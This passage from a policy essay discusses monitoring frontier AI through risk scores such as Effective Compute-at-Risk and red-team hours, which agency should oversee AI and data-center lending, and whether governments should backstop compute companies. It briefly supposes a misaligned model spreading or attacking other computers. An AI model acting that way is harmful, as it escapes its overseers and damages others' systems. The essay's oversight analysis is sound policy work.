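- **Evidence:** test results, transcripts or records of an attack.
- **Security:** who has access to the model, how the developer monitors it and what recent audits found.
- **Risk measures:** the latest values of three scores.

*Effective Compute-at-Risk* estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do. It multiplies training compute by scores for autonomy and reach, each between 0 and 1. If a model was trained with 10^27 operations and scored 0.5 for autonomy and 0.1 for reach, the result would be 5 × 10^25. If the developer then connected it to more systems and its reach score rose to 0.4, the result would quadruple to 2 × 10^26.

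*Cumulative Red-Team Hours* counts the time experts spend trying to make the model misbehave. Hours count for more if the testers are independent and have good access. Mehta's illustrative weights for access are 1.0 for testers with full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for testers who can only send it questions. The *Alignment Robustness Score* measures how consistently the model behaves safely when testers try to trick it or give it long tasks.

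Worse scores would bring stricter controls, including more audits, limits on the tools a model can use and slower deployment. The proposal's "buffer" consists of these controls, not money. Recent trends would set the normal level of control, since a fixed threshold would encourage developers to stay just below it. A model that crossed a preset danger level in testing would face stricter controls immediately. The coordinator would also track an index of how fast the leading developers' combined Compute-at-Risk was growing, and would have to publicly explain its decision on whether to tighten the rules for all of them.

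The index measures autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. Mehta treats this as an advantage, but it can hide a danger that grows across the whole industry. If every developer doubled its models' reach at the same time, the reach scores would not change, though the possible damage would grow. The index also uses test results and benchmark trends, which might catch some of this growth, but fixed scales would detect it better.

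Mehta lists seven ways the system could fail, with remedies for each:

| Failure | Some of the proposed remedies |
|---|---|
| AI companies gain too much influence over the regulator | Waiting periods before officials can join them, and expert government staff |
| Government uses the system to spy on or coerce developers | Legal limits on using the data, and powers that expire unless legislators renew them |
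| The cost of compliance protects large developers | Lighter requirements for small ones |
| Countries adopt different rules | Shared minimum standards |
| Rules slow useful research or drive it underground | Rules only for frontier projects and the main compute providers |
| Developers rush or hide progress to avoid stricter rules | Gradual tightening, audits and penalties |
| Developers improve their scores without reducing the risk | Standard scoring tables and outside audits |

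Mehta considers the gaming of scores the most important structural problem, and banks have gamed their risk scores too. Many banks calculate their own risk with internal models, and they have an incentive to choose assumptions that let them hold less capital. Under the latest Basel rules, if the standard method puts a bank's risk-weighted assets at $100 billion, the bank must count at least $72.5 billion, whatever its own model calculates. A similar minimum for AI would need a standard way to score autonomy, which Mehta leaves for a pilot to develop.

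Mehta acknowledges other limits to the comparison with banking. AI capability has no accounts for auditors to check, as they check a bank's assets against its debts. No market continually reprices the danger of a model the way investors reprice a bank's risk. Once a misaligned system has spread, there is no remedy equivalent to a central bank's lending during a panic. The scores could therefore make regulators feel safer than they should. Mehta proposes testing the scores in exercises, such as a simulated theft of a model, before relying on them.

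The reports would contain nothing about leases, lenders or guarantors, so Mehta's system would not warn of a credit crisis. The system could still use financing records to identify where a large increase in compute was coming. It would start as a voluntary pilot at two US Commerce Department offices, one that controls exports and one that evaluates AI. Neither office can require developers to report incidents.

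### Who should do the monitoring?

A government could give the monitoring to an existing financial regulator, a new AI agency or a joint body. Ramzanali, for example, wants Congress to create an agency for AI and digital markets after a crash.

| Test | Financial regulator | New AI agency | Joint body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to records | Good for lenders, poor for developers and chip makers | Potentially good for developers, but lenders' records would need a separate power | Good for both if the law allows sharing |
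| Independence | Close ties to finance, and in the US a council led by the Treasury Secretary | Likely to recruit from the companies it monitors | Harder for one industry to dominate, though ministers could still interfere |
| Expertise | Credit, collateral and bank failures | Models, chips and security | Both, if each agency sends senior staff |
| Power to act | Can restrict banks, but not training runs | Could restrict training or deployment if Congress agreed | Its members' existing powers, with a risk of delay |

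An existing regulator is the best choice for monitoring credit risk. The Office of Financial Research can already demand lenders' records, and the Federal Reserve can act on what it learns about banks. A new agency would need years to acquire the same powers and staff. The main gap is that financial regulators have no authority over Google, Nvidia and other guarantors, which Congress could fix with a narrow reporting requirement.

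Financial regulators are poorly suited to monitoring training runs. A bank examiner can order a bank to hold more capital against a chip loan, but this would not stop a model that had started to attack other computers. An AI agency would need its own power to inspect developers and restrict a dangerous run.

It would be simpler to keep two authorities, each able to act without the other's permission, and require them to share a few facts than to compromise on a joint body. The Oversight Council already has ten voting members and has not produced a joint account of who lends to data centers. The financial regulator could tell the AI agency each large project's tenant, location, capacity and opening date, but not the interest rate or the lender's other clients. The AI agency could warn the financial regulator if an order was likely to interrupt rent payments.

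Both would need advice from people they regulate, much as the Federal Reserve's founders let bankers advise its national board without sitting on it. Mehta would let developers' technical staff join the working groups in rotation but bar them from cases in which they have an interest. This arrangement seems reasonable for both AI companies and lenders.

Any design would be vulnerable to political change. Mehta notes that the Oversight Council tightened its rules for designating nonbank companies in 2023 and proposed a partial reversal in 2026. A new agency could change direction just as quickly after an election, unless Congress wrote its main duties into law.

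### The case against a new monitor

Officials may already be watching closely enough. Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook said in October that private credit did not seem to be adding risk to the financial system at the time (Volkova, 2026, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*). The Federal Reserve now publishes figures on data center debt, and its chair, Kevin Warsh, said in November that its staff had begun modeling what would happen if AI disappointed investors, as Lichtenberg reports.

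These are good reasons not to build a large agency in a hurry, but the present data may still be inadequate. Cook also wanted more information about private credit. In a Federal Reserve survey of 23 market contacts last autumn, 87 percent named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in the spring. The survey reflects investors' fears more than their potential losses, which better data would show.

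A more serious objection is that the government has not fully used the powers it already has. If the Treasury does not want the Office of Financial Research to investigate data center loans, a new agency under the same administration might not investigate them either. The office could start by asking the twenty largest lenders how much they are owed on data centers, listed by tenant and guarantor. Any gaps in their answers would show Congress which new powers were necessary.

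New reporting rules could also shift borrowing to lenders that do not have to report. If only banks and insurers had to report, a developer could borrow from a foreign fund instead. A rule that applied to the project, whoever financed it, would be harder to avoid. Even then, a US authority would have little power over a data center abroad with foreign lenders.

Finally, monitoring a company's borrowing can encourage it to borrow more. Investors may assume that a government that studies a company closely will not let it fail, and so lend to it at lower interest rates. Congress told the Oversight Council to end such expectations, but when the Council designates a company, investors learn that its failure could be dangerous. An authority could reduce this moral hazard by publishing totals instead of a list of important companies, and by having no money of its own to lend.

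## A public lender of last resort for compute

A public lender could keep a sound company in business until private lenders returned. The idea is more than two hundred years old and has always come with conditions, because a lender that helps everyone covers the worst borrowers' losses.

### Bagehot's rule

Henry Thornton, a London banker and member of Parliament, set out most of the principle of a lender of last resort in *Paper Credit* (1802). When people hoard cash, he argued, the Bank of England should lend more, or sound merchants will fail. But the Bank should not rescue every reckless country bank, because that would encourage others to be reckless. Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, gave the rule its best-known form in *Lombard Street* (1873). Economists usually summarize it as lending freely to solvent borrowers, on good collateral, at a high rate.

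Lending freely matters because people withdraw their money when they think the cash will run out, and grudging lending confirms their fear. Solvency matters because an insolvent borrower cannot repay the loan and uses it to pay whichever creditors arrive first, leaving less for the others.

Good collateral protects the lender and saves time. A lender can value a bond quickly, but nobody can audit a bank in an afternoon, as Strong found at Knickerbocker. Bagehot wanted the Bank to accept whatever counted as good security in ordinary times, because even a sound borrower can look bankrupt at panic prices.

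The high rate deters borrowers who could get money elsewhere and gives the rest a reason to repay early. In Bagehot's day it also helped keep gold in the country. Thornton did not require a high rate, because usury laws then capped interest at 5 percent.

The Bank of England came close to following the rule in May 1866. It refused to help Overend, Gurney & Co., a large finance house that was almost certainly insolvent. When Overend failed and panic spread, the Bank lent about £4 million in a day to other borrowers and raised its rate to 10 percent. New York's clearing house did something similar in 1907, though only for its members.

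A central bank can lend freely because it can create money. A lender of last resort for compute would therefore lend dollars to companies that own or rent computers. It could do little about a shortage of computers, because it cannot create chips.

### What the Federal Reserve can do now

In July 1932, Congress gave the Federal Reserve emergency lending power under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act. The Reserve Banks made only 123 loans under it in the next four years, totaling about $1.5 million, and then none until 2008. That year the Federal Reserve used it to help JPMorgan buy the investment bank Bear Stearns and to lend the insurer AIG an initial $85 billion.

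Many members of Congress thought these were rescues of particular companies, and in 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act narrowed the power. The Federal Reserve filled in some of the details with a rule in 2015. Together they require the following:

- The circumstances must be "unusual and exigent". Normally at least five members of the Board must vote for the program, and the Treasury Secretary must approve it in advance.
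- The program must be open to a broad group, which the 2015 rule defines as at least five eligible borrowers. It cannot exist to help one company avoid bankruptcy.
- Borrowers must be unable to get adequate credit elsewhere, and they cannot be insolvent.
- The collateral must be good enough to protect taxpayers from losses.
- The interest rate must be higher than the market rate in normal times.

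This is close to Bagehot's rule, with a ban on individual rescues added. The legal test of solvency is fairly weak, however. It depends mainly on whether a company is in bankruptcy or has recently stopped paying its debts, so a company could pass while running out of money. The Federal Reserve can find a borrower insolvent on other grounds, but it would have to decide quickly.

The emergency lending power extends to companies outside finance. In March 2020, when the pandemic froze the bond market, the Federal Reserve announced two programs to buy bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The programs had a combined limit of $750 billion. One bought about $14 billion of bonds and bond funds, while the other, which would have lent to companies directly, made no loans. Companies sold record amounts of bonds after the announcement, mostly to private investors.

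Treasury money covered the first losses on those programs. A law passed in December 2020 bars the Treasury from using its main emergency fund to back copies of them, so repeating them in the same form would probably require an act of Congress.

### Loans, guarantees, bailouts and public computers

People often use "backstop" and "bailout" for several different things, and each leaves the public with a different risk.

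| Measure | What the government does | Who bears the loss if the company fails |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency loan | Lends for a short time against good collateral | Owners and other creditors, unless the collateral falls short |
| Loan guarantee | Promises to repay private lenders, usually before the project begins | The government, up to the amount of its promise |
| Bailout | Gives a failing company money, or a loan no careful lender would make | The government, in place of owners or creditors |
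| Public ownership | Takes some or all of the shares | The government, which also shares any profit |
| Public supply of compute | Owns or rents computers for public uses | Depends on who owns the computers |

An emergency loan becomes a bailout if the lender overvalues the collateral. A bailout can still make a profit, so the distinction depends on what a careful lender would have done at the time.

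### A cloud company shut out of the bond market

Suppose a cloud company makes a profit of $40 billion a year. It has to repay $15 billion of bonds this spring and wants to borrow $50 billion for new data centers. Then investors stop buying new bonds, even from the safest borrowers.

This company is clearly solvent and could afford a high rate for a few months. It has property to pledge, or a public lender could buy its bonds, as in 2020. But it may not need the money, since it can repay the $15 billion by postponing some construction. Bagehot's rule doesn't justify lending it the other $50 billion. The rule is meant to protect existing businesses from a sudden shortage of cash, and a company that has to build more slowly is not in danger of failing.

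A real freeze is also different from a rise in interest rates. JRJ (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reported in late October that yields on the highest-rated data center bonds had risen from under 5 percent to almost 7 percent during the year. At least 18 riskier data center deals yielded 10 percent or more. Yet the technology giants raised tens of billions of dollars that week. Borrowing had become more expensive, but they could still get adequate credit.

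A useful test is whether sound companies in other industries could still sell bonds. If grocers and railroads couldn't either, a program open to them as well as to AI companies would fit the 2020 precedent. If only AI companies couldn't, investors would probably be making a judgment about AI, and a public lender would need good reason to think it knew better. A program for the five hyperscalers might meet the minimum number of borrowers in the 2015 rule, but it would be hard to describe as broad.

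### A neocloud whose only tenant has defaulted

Suppose a neocloud owes $3.5 billion. Its tenant was due to bring in $900 million every six months, after running costs, for the remaining three years of the neocloud's chips' useful life. The table shows what that income is worth today at an interest rate of 5 percent per half-year.

| After the default | Value of future income | Value minus debt |
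|---|---|---|
| The tenant recovers and pays as planned | $4.57 billion | +$1.07 billion |
| A new tenant pays the same after six months | $3.71 billion | +$0.21 billion |
| A new tenant starts at once, but income is a third lower | $3.05 billion | −$0.45 billion |
| A new tenant starts after six months, and income is a third lower | $2.47 billion | −$1.03 billion |

In the second row the neocloud has a liquidity problem. It needs about $690 million to make its first payment, and it would survive with a loan. In the last two rows it is insolvent. On the day the tenant defaults, nobody knows which row applies. That depends largely on whether the tenant defaulted because of its own mistakes or because the whole industry has too many chips.

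Collateral is a problem even in the second row, because the existing lenders have first claim on the chips and a public lender would rank behind them. The payment would reduce the older debt, so the new loan would have some cover, but the public lender would start to lose money if the assets turned out to be worth 6 percent less than expected. An error of 6 percent is small for chips, which lose value quickly, as the earlier loan arithmetic showed.

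Section 13(3) would not allow a program for this neocloud alone. It might allow one for many neoclouds, which could well get into trouble together. JRJ reports that Elon Musk warned hundreds of them could fail. But with rents falling, many of the borrowers in such a program would be insolvent.

Bankruptcy already does much of what a public lender would do. Under US law, a court can stop creditors from seizing the chips and give a new private lender priority for repayment, so the computers can keep running while the owner looks for tenants. The old lenders may take a loss, but they charged interest for that risk.

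### An AI developer whose revenue falls short

Suppose a developer expected $60 billion in revenue next year but will get $40 billion. It has promised to spend $65 billion, mostly on compute, and has $10 billion in cash. It needs another $15 billion to get through the year. After that, it will have no cash and the same gap between revenue and costs. A loan at 12 percent would add $1.8 billion a year to those costs.

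Lending makes sense only if revenue is about to grow very fast. It might, but this is a bet on the company's future. Shareholders normally make such bets because they gain if the company succeeds, whereas a lender at best gets its money back with interest.

The collateral is poor as well. The developer rents most of its chips. Its models might be worth a great deal, but a competitor's better model could destroy much of that value in a month, and the staff could leave. Unpaid customer bills of, say, $4 billion would be decent collateral, but an ordinary bank would probably lend against them.

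Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether revenue is late or will never come. JRJ lists confusion about OpenAI's revenue forecasts among the events that unsettled lenders in October. The developer's suppliers are better placed to judge. They could accept lower payments for a year, and they have good reason to if the alternative is an empty data center.

### Would it be enough to support the lenders?

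A government could let compute companies fail and lend to the banks, insurers and funds that had lent to them. Banks can already borrow from the Federal Reserve against a wide range of loans. Many insurers can borrow from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of government-sponsored lenders. Private credit funds have no comparable source, but the Federal Reserve has set up temporary programs for other parts of the bond and loan markets.

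Supporting the lenders would probably be enough to stop a data center crash from cutting off credit to everyone else. A hospital that wants a loan needs its bank to have cash, and it matters little to the hospital who owns a neocloud. Supporting the lenders also keeps public officials from deciding which AI company survives.

A public lender of last resort would not bring back lending to data centers, because banks with plenty of cash can still refuse a neocloud, and after a crash they would often be right to. It also would not help an insolvent lender, such as an insurer whose losses on data center debt exceeded its capital.

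That insurer's customers already have some protection. Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, points out that state guaranty funds pay policyholders' claims when a life insurer becomes insolvent. Private equity firms own many life insurers, and Dayen argues that the firms use these insurers as dumping grounds for bad loans. The owner earns fees for arranging the loans and can lose the capital it put into the insurer, but others bear part of any further loss.

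This is only partly a bailout. The funds do not rescue the insurer's owners, and they pay each customer only up to a limit, commonly $250,000 for an annuity. Other insurers provide the money, although many states let them recover some of it through lower taxes. Still, Dayen has identified a real weakness, because customers with this protection have less reason to ask what their insurer owns, and state regulators have to check on their behalf.

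### OpenAI's backstop remark

In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* interviewed Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, about how the company would pay for its chips. Friar said OpenAI was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government 'backstop'*, she then described "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", which she said would reduce the cost of borrowing and let a project carry more debt. She answered "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment.

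Friar was right about how a guarantee works. Suppose a project costs $10 billion, fails, and sells for $6 billion.

| | No guarantee | Full federal guarantee of the debt |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's own money | $3 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Debt | $7 billion at 11% | $9.5 billion at 5.5% |
| Interest in the first year | $770 million | $523 million |
| Owner's loss | $3 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Lenders' loss | $1 billion | $0 |
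| Government's loss | $0 | $3.5 billion |

With a government guarantee, the owner borrows more, pays less interest and has much less to lose. The government takes most of the loss if the project fails and earns at most a fee for the guarantee if it succeeds.

Later the same day Friar wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had "muddied the point". On November 6 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied on X, "There will be no federal bailout for AI" (Dataconomy, *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal*, 2025). He added that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place.

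Sacks ruled out a rescue after something went wrong, but Friar had described a guarantee given beforehand. The next day, unnamed officials told Bloomberg that a financial backstop was not under consideration either (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025). Yet Ramzanali notes that a July 2025 executive order had encouraged federal agencies to support data centers in ways that could include loans and loan guarantees.

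OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers. He said taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions (The National, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says he doesn't want US guarantee for AI investment*, 2025). He suggested that governments build and own computing capacity, and The Decoder reports that he was open to cheap government loans for such projects if the public got the benefit. He made an exception for chip manufacturing, where he thought public money should support the whole industry.

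On October 27, nine days before the interview, OpenAI's chief of global affairs wrote to the White House about federal support (Lehane 2025). According to PYMNTS, he recommended grants and loan guarantees for manufacturers in the AI supply chain, and OpenAI had gone further in a September white paper by asking for federal guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips. Such guarantees help the buyer as well as the factory, and closely resemble what Friar described.

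Senator Warren emphasized this in a letter to Sacks that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. She supported tax credits and guarantees for critical industries in principle, but objected to taxpayers taking the risk while executives and investors kept the gains. She also suspected OpenAI of deliberately tying itself to the government and the wider economy so that officials would have to rescue it. OpenAI's requests are equally consistent with that strategy and with wanting cheaper loans.

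### The argument in late 2026

The Trump administration has kept to its position in public. Treasury Secretary Bessent again said that AI would get no bailout, according to *The credit cracks are spreading from empty offices to the AI boom* by the investment blogger Mark (2026). Opposition to a bailout now comes from both parties. On the right, Horowitz (2026) writes in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* that the government is drifting back to the "too big to fail" doctrine of 2008. On the left, Sherer urges officials in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* to prepare now to refuse a bailout.

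Some critics think the rescue has already begun with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill that would make it easier to get permits for data centers and other projects. *Comments from the Editors* (2026), by former Federal Reserve governor Sarah Bloom Raskin and Kristina Karlsson, calls the bill the start of an AI bailout. *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) describes it as part of a White House plan to shield AI from economic reality. Faster permits are worth money to developers, but they do not pay a failed company's debts, and by speeding up construction the bill could make a glut of data centers worse.

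Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, has talked about nationalizing AI companies, a more drastic step. In June 2026 he predicted that full nationalization would become the left's mainstream position within two years (Constantin 2026, *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%*). In September he told CNBC that the companies could deal with their liability only by going to the government and saying "Nationalize us, please."

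According to *Palantir CEO Says AI Apocalypse Hype Is Mostly About Dodging Liability* (Novak, 2026), Karp thinks customers will sue AI developers for using their private data, and that no investor can accept the unlimited liability of a company that says it might cause a catastrophe. He was describing what he believes the developers want, and he expected nationalization to destroy much of their value. He also doubted that they would ever file to go public, but Anthropic filed the following month.

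A lender of last resort could do nothing about this kind of liability, because large enough damages would make a developer insolvent. Congress could protect developers from lawsuits without buying shares, by capping their liability as it did for nuclear power plants in 1957.

### A public cloud from failed data centers

Ramzanali would refuse bailouts to AI companies, related technology companies and the financial firms that lost money on them. If the government gave any relief, he would want the public to get something in return, such as shares. He doubts that refusals last, and cites Silicon Valley Bank. In 2023 the government protected all of the bank's depositors, though its shareholders lost their money, even though the bank was not officially designated as systemically important.

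Ramzanali's alternative is for the government to buy the computers. Neoclouds and special purpose vehicles might go bankrupt after a crash, and courts might auction their data centers at very low prices. Congress could let state computing programs bid for them, as well as the research centers, mostly national laboratories, that run the government's supercomputers. The computers could then join the National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot that gives researchers access to computing. Ramzanali wants this public cloud to exist alongside private ones, as public libraries do alongside bookshops.

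The plan has advantages. The public buys after the old owners and lenders have taken their losses, and researchers get computers that might otherwise sit idle. The plan would also give small developers and universities a supplier that does not compete with them, if Congress let them use it.

But the purchase price may be the smaller part of the cost. A 245-megawatt campus, the size of River Bend, would use about $107 million of electricity a year if it ran constantly at $50 per megawatt-hour. Replacing about $6.9 billion of chips every five years would cost another $1.4 billion a year. A public cloud could save most of that by keeping old chips, which would suit much scientific work but would soon be useless for training frontier models.

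The price could also be less of a bargain than it looks. If lenders knew the government planned to buy failed data centers, they would expect higher prices at auction and lend more beforehand. Ramzanali warns public bidders not to push prices up. Bidders could go further by setting a maximum price in advance, based on what the computers were worth to researchers, and withdrawing if private buyers offered more.

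Altman's idea of a government computing reserve sounds similar to a lender of last resort, but how much it would help companies in trouble depends on when the government buys. It would be a valuable customer for them if it ordered billions of dollars of new chips during a slump, but if it waited to buy used computers from a bankruptcy court, it would mostly benefit itself.

### The case for a backstop

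The best economic argument for a backstop is that forced sales can ruin sound companies. If ten neoclouds had to sell chips in the same month, the price could fall far below what the chips would earn over their remaining life. Other neoclouds' collateral would then lose value, and their lenders might ask for repayment. A public lender could stop this by lending against assets based on their long-term earnings, as Bagehot wanted the Bank of England to do with bonds.

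The argument is stronger for buildings than for chips, which lose value while a lender waits for a better price. A program that accepted buildings and power equipment as collateral, but not chips, would be safer, though it would exclude most of what a neocloud owns.

National security is a popular argument for a public lender of last resort because governments increasingly depend on AI. Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, expects Washington to treat computing as strategic infrastructure and refuse to let large data centers go dark. It would then end up backing their debt, as it did with mortgages in 2008. Feeley may be right about the politics, but keeping data centers running does not require backing their debt. A bankrupt data center can keep running under a new owner, so the government can protect the computers and still let the lenders lose money. It can also buy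 the capacity it needs under contract and block a sale to a hostile foreign buyer.

The argument for a public lender that best fits the history is that private firms would otherwise do the rescuing. In November 1907 a large brokerage firm was close to failing and had pledged shares of the Tennessee Coal, Iron and Railroad Company as collateral for its loans. Morgan arranged for U.S. Steel, the country's largest steelmaker, which his firm had created, to buy the company. President Theodore Roosevelt agreed not to object on antitrust grounds. The panic eased, and U.S. Steel had acquired a competitor.

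Google, Amazon and Nvidia could be in the same position in an AI crash. They have already guaranteed or invested in many of the weaker companies, and JRJ quotes an analyst at Citadel Securities who thinks they may carry a growing share of the risk, sometimes only because the market expects them to step in. They could choose which neoclouds to save and take over the best sites of the rest. A public lender would give a solvent neocloud another option. It would not help an insolvent one stay independent, though competition regulators could still stop the largest companies from buying everything.

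### What a backstop would encourage

Lenders were becoming more careful in the fall of 2026. JRJ reports that one hedge fund refused a data center deal because a party to the contract could leave if the project ran three months late. KKR was avoiding remote sites that would be hard to reuse, and the investment firm Carlyle had turned down several recent deals. A regulator would want lenders to be this careful, but they would have less reason to be if they expected a public lender to take over bad loans.

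Bagehot's high rate and strict collateral reduce this moral hazard but do not remove it. The 2010 rules help by preventing the Federal Reserve from promising to save any particular company. But officials can change their minds in a crisis, and lenders know it. A refusal to save a company is more believable if the government has another way to protect the public, such as a plan to keep important data centers running through bankruptcy.

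A backstop could also entrench today's leaders. A program like the one in 2020, for companies with good credit ratings, would admit Alphabet but exclude almost every neocloud and new developer. Investors would lend to Alphabet even more cheaply. Opening the program to weaker companies would be fairer to newcomers, but it would let in more insolvent borrowers. If one of the five frontier companies fails and others can take its place, as Sacks argues, the public has little reason to pay to keep it.

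Finally, cheaper borrowing would lead to more computing capacity. In the guarantee example, an owner with $3 billion could build one project without federal help and six with it. An emergency loan program would have a much smaller effect because it would lend only in a crisis, but lenders who counted on it would still charge less in good years. Some people would welcome the extra capacity because they want the United States to stay ahead of China. People who think frontier AI is already advancing faster than developers can make it safe would have reason to see it as a drawback, even if every loan is repaid.
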